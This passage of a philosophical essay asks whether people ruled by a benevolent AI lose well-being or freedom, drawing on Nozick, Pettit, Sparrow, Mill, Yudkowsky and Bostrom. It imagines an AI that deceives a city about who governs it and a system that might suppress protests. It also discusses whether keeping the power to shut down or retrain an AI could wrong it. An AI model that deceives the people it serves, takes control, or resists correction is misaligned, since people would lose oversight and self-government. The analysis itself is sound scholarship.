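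Keeping the power to take back control for that long could itself become an injustice to the AI systems. Patel asked whether people really wanted "gods who are enslaved forever". Christiano saw a significant chance that people will eventually build AI systems it would be seriously wrong to mistreat. A right to switch off or retrain such a system would look morally very different from a right to cancel a software contract. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them.

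Christiano's answer was to avoid that position. If AI systems might be more than tools, he would rather companies did not build large numbers of them to make money. People could keep the power to take back control without wronging anyone only if the systems had no interests of their own, or none that this power harmed.

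## Why life without influence may be bad even for satisfied people

Suppose AI systems steered the future as well as people would have done, so that later generations lost nothing. The people living under those systems might still lack something that makes a life go well. To see what that could be, imagine a city whose residents are healthy, safe and pleased with their lives, while an AI system decides everything important, such as how to police the streets, what to build and which laws apply. The residents' knowledge and attitudes can vary:

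- In the deceived city, residents believe that their council is in charge. The news reports that the AI has carried out the council's decisions, but it hasn't.
- In the informed city, everyone knows that the council's votes change nothing. Residents still enjoy their lives, though many would prefer to have a say.
- In the approving city, everyone knows, and nearly everyone is glad to leave the decisions to the AI.

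According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist therefore thinks the differences between these cities affect the residents' well-being only if they change how the residents feel.

### Deception and the experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. The machine can make them feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend, and they don't know that they are in the tank. His argument runs roughly as follows:

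1. The machine would give a person a more pleasant life than they would otherwise have.
2. If hedonism is true, that life would be better for them.
3. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, even if the machine worked perfectly and nobody outside needed their help.
4. The best explanation is that something besides experience affects how good a life is.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

The fourth step is the disputed one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people valuing something doesn't prove it is valuable. For example, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not necessarily making a mistake.

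Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter a machine that would simulate any experience a person wanted while they floated in a tank. People want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

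Residents of the deceived city have much more than the person in the tank, including real children and real friends. They are wrong about one large fact, which is who runs their city. In 1989 Nozick added an example that is closer to their situation. He asked whether parents would want their child to have a happy life that depended on undetected lies, in which critics only pretended to admire the child's art and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs. A councillor who takes pride in reforms that never happened is in much the same position as that child, while a resident who never cared about politics has lost less.

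Everyone in the city shares the illusion, which Nozick thought might make it less objectionable but would not make it acceptable.

### What the experiments found

Hedonists reply that people may refuse the experience machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may doubt that it would work, worry about their families or prefer the life they already have. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are.

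In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He told students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told one group of 24 that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and another group of 24 that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told a third group of 24 only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

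Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year philosophy and marketing students either Nozick's original case or one of several new ones. In the case designed to be least biased, students chose whether a stranger called Boris should live in an experience machine or in reality. Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in each, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. He could no longer switch back and forth, so neither option would preserve his old life.

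But Boris would be happier in the machine, so someone could choose it for him and still think that reality has some value. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore repeated the survey with 81 people recruited online and told them the two lives would be equally happy.

| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's original machine or stay in reality | 16% |
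| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up to an unfamiliar life | 59% |
| Weijers | Happier machine life or reality, for Boris | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland | Equally happy machine life or reality, for Boris | 10% |

The encyclopedia cites only the prison result from De Brigard's experiment. This makes the reversal look stronger than it was, since hardly anyone would leave a pleasant life for prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students would have turned down wealth in the real world. But with 24 students in a group, each answer moves the result by about 4 percentage points.

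Status quo bias also explains less of Weijers's result than it seems to. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Boris than in Nozick's original case. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes about 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the fact that Boris had already lived both ways. Only Boris's history directly changed what counted as the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also have weakened the bias.

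Relationships seem to matter a great deal. In 2018 workshop slides, Weijers reported that 42 per cent of 140 Americans surveyed online thought they should accept a place in a machine. The figure was 68 per cent in another group of 101, who were told that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own. So part of what people want from reality is the company of the people they love, which residents of the deceived city still have.

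Cosker-Rowland's result looks like strong evidence against hedonism. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. But they did have to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

A stronger objection is that, in this version, Boris loses no happiness by living in reality. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should therefore choose the real life, because there is a 5 per cent chance that reality is worth something in itself. The survey shows that few people are certain of hedonism, but not that it is false. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in.

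Cosker-Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, which fits the table well. If that is right, many people would object to the deceived city when an honest one would be just as pleasant, but would accept the deception if the alternative were miserable enough.

The approving city contains no deception, so most of this argument doesn't apply to it. But Nozick didn't think true beliefs were enough. He said people also want to alter reality and create something new in it, and to choose freely rather than merely seem to choose. Residents of the approving city understand their government accurately but can do nothing to change it.

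Two surveys bear on whether people care about making real choices. In a 2011 version of the Boris case, people in the machine still made their own decisions, and just over 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for him. In the later version, people in the machine only *felt* as if they were making decisions, and 55 per cent chose it. This is weak evidence, because the students came from different years and the difference could easily be chance. Still, it gives no sign that losing real choice put many of them off.

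### Would a kind master make people unfree?

Residents of the informed city aren't mistaken about anything, but many people would say they aren't free. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why. It belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want, whereas on a more familiar view it is enough that nobody does stop them. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's own judgement and nothing forces the interferer to follow what the people affected see as their interests. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a row of open doors, in which freedom also requires "that there be no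 doorkeeper who can close a door".

Suppose two residents want to keep a vegetable garden. One has a legal right to the land and can defend it in a court the city has to obey. The other has the garden only because the AI's current plans don't affect it. Both might keep their gardens for the rest of their lives, but on Pettit's view only the resident with the legal right is free to do so.

A kind master who interferes only for people's own good still dominates them, because the master decides what is good for them. Laws also restrict what people do, but they don't have to dominate anyone if people can effectively contest them.

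Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI that is far more intelligent than people. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people are lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that people would still be pets even if the machines were kind. He doesn't think it would be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and then do it. He argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can also check the government when it fails to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it, which people could not do to an AI that outthought them.

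If Sparrow is right, residents of the approving city are as unfree as those of the informed one, just as a slave who loves his master is still a slave. The domination argument would therefore apply equally to both cities, whereas Nozick's argument is much weaker for the approving city. Approval would remove only some of the further harms that Sparrow describes. He expects people to live in fear of the machine, try to please it and struggle to make plans, but contented residents wouldn't.

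Contentment also makes domination harder to detect. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow says the test is a reliable guide to whether people are dominated only if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. Residents of the deceived city would pass because they think they are in charge.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument would also count against a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere in people's choices and whom they couldn't overthrow. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must then reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state free of domination.

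The comparison with God is useful, but it doesn't show that a friendly AI would leave people free. Someone could admit that God would dominate people and still welcome him because he would bring justice. Similarly, people might reasonably decide that an end to disease and war was worth some of their freedom. Freedom would then be one good among several, and domination alone wouldn't be enough to support Sparrow's conclusion that a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous.

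Another objection applies even to cities without AI. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that people need the power to resist their government to be free, but that a people with that much power could also dominate any individual. If he is right, no city is entirely free of domination, and what matters is how much there is and who has the power. However, human majorities change, so someone who loses one vote may win the next, while residents under an AI they can't remove have no such prospect.

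### An AI without a will of its own

Domination in Pettit's sense requires someone who has the power to decide. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he compares his ideal of freedom from domination with a similar ideal defended by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which rejects "rule by a will other than one's own". But the AI that runs the city might have no will. It might be a program that has no intentions and selects whatever keeps complaints low. A drought can ruin farmers without dominating them, and perhaps the AI does not dominate the city's residents either.

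One answer is that if a company can rewrite the program whenever it likes, the company dominates the residents, and the program is only its tool. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even fairly innocent-looking AI systems can dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on such systems. But this answer fails if the company has lost control too, as might happen if people gradually lose influence until nobody is in charge.

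A broader definition would avoid the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists broadly agree that domination is a kind of unconstrained, unjust power, and that "agents or systems" can have it. By this definition a mindless program could dominate people, but so might markets and bureaucracies. If so, residents of an ordinary city are already less free than they think, and the AI would be making an existing problem worse.

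Looking at what the program does may be more helpful than asking whether it has a mind. A system that keeps complaints low will respond to a protest movement, perhaps by giving its leaders what they want or by making it harder for them to meet, whereas a drought doesn't get worse because farmers dig wells. For the residents, this is much like facing an opponent who wants to stay in power, whether or not the system experiences wanting. Pettit's argument applies fairly well to such a system, and much less well to one that follows fixed rules and ignores what people do about them.

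Sparrow thinks people would be free only if an AI were incapable of turning against them. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a system with them would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we still consider them agents. But Sparrow also points out that if the AI's motives were fixed, any mistake in its idea of people's interests would be permanent.

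Other writers define domination by what power is used for. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) contrasts domination with assistance. Assistance supports a person's ability to choose because the choice matters to that person's own idea of a good life, while domination shapes their conduct to serve someone else's goals, without regard for that idea. By this definition, a truly helpful AI would be assisting people even if nobody could remove it. An AI that pursued high satisfaction ratings would be closer to dominating them, however pleasant its rule, because it would be using residents to produce ratings.

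### Living one's own life

If the AI has no will and no company controls it, residents may have no master. They might still be missing something, because someone or something else makes decisions that they could have made.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people develop their judgement and character by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. He also thought that someone guided safely along a good path by others would be worth less as a human being than someone who had chosen it. In the twentieth century, Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. He thought that autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

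Some of this defence depends on practical benefits that AI could also provide, such as exercises that train people's judgement. But if choosing is part of what makes a life good, better decisions by somebody else can't fully replace it.

Nozick tested a similar idea with what he called a result machine, which produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. If a resident would have founded a school, the school appears, and real children learn in it. Nozick still found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". An AI that runs a city well is a kind of result machine, and even if the residents approve of the results, they didn't produce them.

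How much authorship residents lose depends on what the AI decides. If it runs the courts, roads and police but lets people choose their work, partners and beliefs, most of them will have as much control over their own lives as before, but they will lose the shared authorship of deciding together what sort of city to live in. If the AI also chooses their careers and partners, Mill's and Raz's arguments apply fully. These cases overlap, because a system that plans the economy also decides which careers exist.

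Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, a fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels that resembles the approving city. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health and have almost everything they want. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have replaced the people as main characters. He makes the same complaint about the Narnia stories, in which four children fight a witch, but a powerful lion does the work that matters and doesn't seem to need them.

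He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and technology without any Minds around. He doesn't object to superior intelligence as such, and thinks people should be able to grow into Minds over time. But he wants existing people to decide what kind of galaxy to create before they share it with beings who would overshadow them.

Yudkowsky points out that the elaborate games people play in the Culture have no lasting consequences. People there also justify their comfortable lives by helping less advanced civilisations. He doubts that this can give them a purpose, since any Mind could do the work better and they would eventually run out of people to rescue. He writes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed".

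His question has the same weakness as the survey about two equally happy lives. If people would lose nothing else by removing the Minds, even a slight preference for being in charge would settle the answer. Yudkowsky imagines a critic objecting that people couldn't keep everything else without the Minds, and replies that the Minds are then a necessary evil. Even if so, that doesn't show how great an evil they are. One reader argued that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Another pointed out that if people can become Minds, somebody will do it first and overshadow everyone else.

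Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is more optimistic about what would be left for people to do if machines could do everything better. He argues that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and purposes they set for themselves or one another. Everyday life offers some support for this. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still play chess. People climb mountains even though nobody needs them to reach the top. And a machine can't visit a sick friend in someone's place, because the friend wants to see that person.

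Most of these things could exist in the approving city, so a life there could be far from empty. Bostrom's answer works less well for purposes that depend on shaping society. A resident who wants to make the city fairer can't replace that aim with a hobby, and a political game whose results the AI ignores wouldn't achieve it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested putting people in simulations where they could be heroes to digital companions who really admired them. The friendships might be real, but the proposal would still have much of what Nozick disliked about the experience machine, because the danger would be staged.

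People who didn't want to matter wouldn't have this problem. Yudkowsky mentions giving human-level minds a different emotional makeup as an alternative to keeping superintelligences away from them. Residents of the approving city might have stopped wanting to matter without anyone redesigning them.

### When approval counts as evidence

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, though it has learned nothing new about them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain what he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, as a Stoic might.

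Residents who have no say in how their city is run may likewise stop wanting one, perhaps just because it is unpleasant to want the impossible. This can happen without anyone manipulating them, unlike in the cases that concerned Lukes, where other people shape what someone wants.

Adapting isn't always a mistake. Someone who loses their hearing may discover new interests and live very well, and it would be insulting to tell them their happiness doesn't count. The adaptive-preference argument therefore casts doubt on the residents' own word as a reason to think life in the approving city is good, but it doesn't show that life there is bad.

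Their approval is evidence that the system is good only to the extent that they would have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose an outsider thinks at first that the AI is equally likely to govern well or badly, and that 95 per cent of residents would approve if it governed well. The outsider then asks one resident at random, who approves:

| Share who would approve of a bad system | Chance that the system is good, given one resident's approval |
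|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

If residents would come to like almost any system, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their approval about whether the system is good. Asking more residents doesn't help if they have all adapted in the same way.

Residents' approval of the AI is more informative when they can compare it with something else. If people who have governed themselves in another city move in, stay for five years and still prefer the AI, their approval counts for more than that of people who have known nothing else. Approval also counts for more if it survives residents learning in full how they came to feel it, or if it falls when services get worse. Residents who chose the system before it took over were at least not reacting to the loss of an alternative, though their grandchildren might be.

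De Brigard's students suggest that people can strongly prefer a familiar life, since half of them would have stayed in a machine instead of becoming rich in Monaco. People born in the approving city might find self-government strange and risky for the same reason, and readers who are used to voting may dislike the city only because it is unfamiliar. Weijers tried to reduce this bias by describing someone who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. A fair test of the city would need real people who had lived both there and under self-government, and nobody has done so yet.

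### What a consistent hedonist should say

A hedonist should say that life is equally good in all three cities if it feels equally good. On this view, if residents of the informed city resent their position, their lives are slightly worse than those of the deceived residents. A hedonist must also accept that telling the deceived residents the truth would harm them if it made them unhappy and changed nothing else. Many people will find this hard to believe, but the surveys show that a sizeable minority, and sometimes a majority, would make a similar trade.

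Hedonists still have good reasons to worry about the system. They value pleasure, but the AI raises reported satisfaction, and people who have stopped expecting much may report being satisfied without enjoying life. The residents might also have been much happier under a different system and have no way to find out.

Influence is also useful as insurance. Suppose the AI makes residents 10 per cent happier than they would be if they governed themselves, but each year has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a way that permanently ends all happiness in the city. That happiness would last about 100 years on average, so a self-governing city that could correct its mistakes would produce more happiness in total if it lasted longer than about 110 years.

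Hedonism about well-being is a view only about what is good for a person. It doesn't imply that people should care only about themselves, so a hedonist can object to the system if it neglects animals, outsiders or people not yet born.

Hedonists can also allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Suppose a hedonist is 90 per cent sure of hedonism and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that having real influence is worth a fifth of a life's pleasure. On a simple calculation, influence is then worth giving up 2 per cent of that pleasure. This assumes that the two theories measure value on a common scale, which is open to dispute. The calculation gives the hedonist a reason to keep some influence if that means losing little pleasure, but not if it means losing much.

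Suppose the AI makes everyone as happy as they could be, neglects nobody and will never fail. A hedonist who is certain of hedonism then has no remaining objection on the residents' behalf, and should be willing to move to any of the three cities, including the one where the council's votes are a sham.
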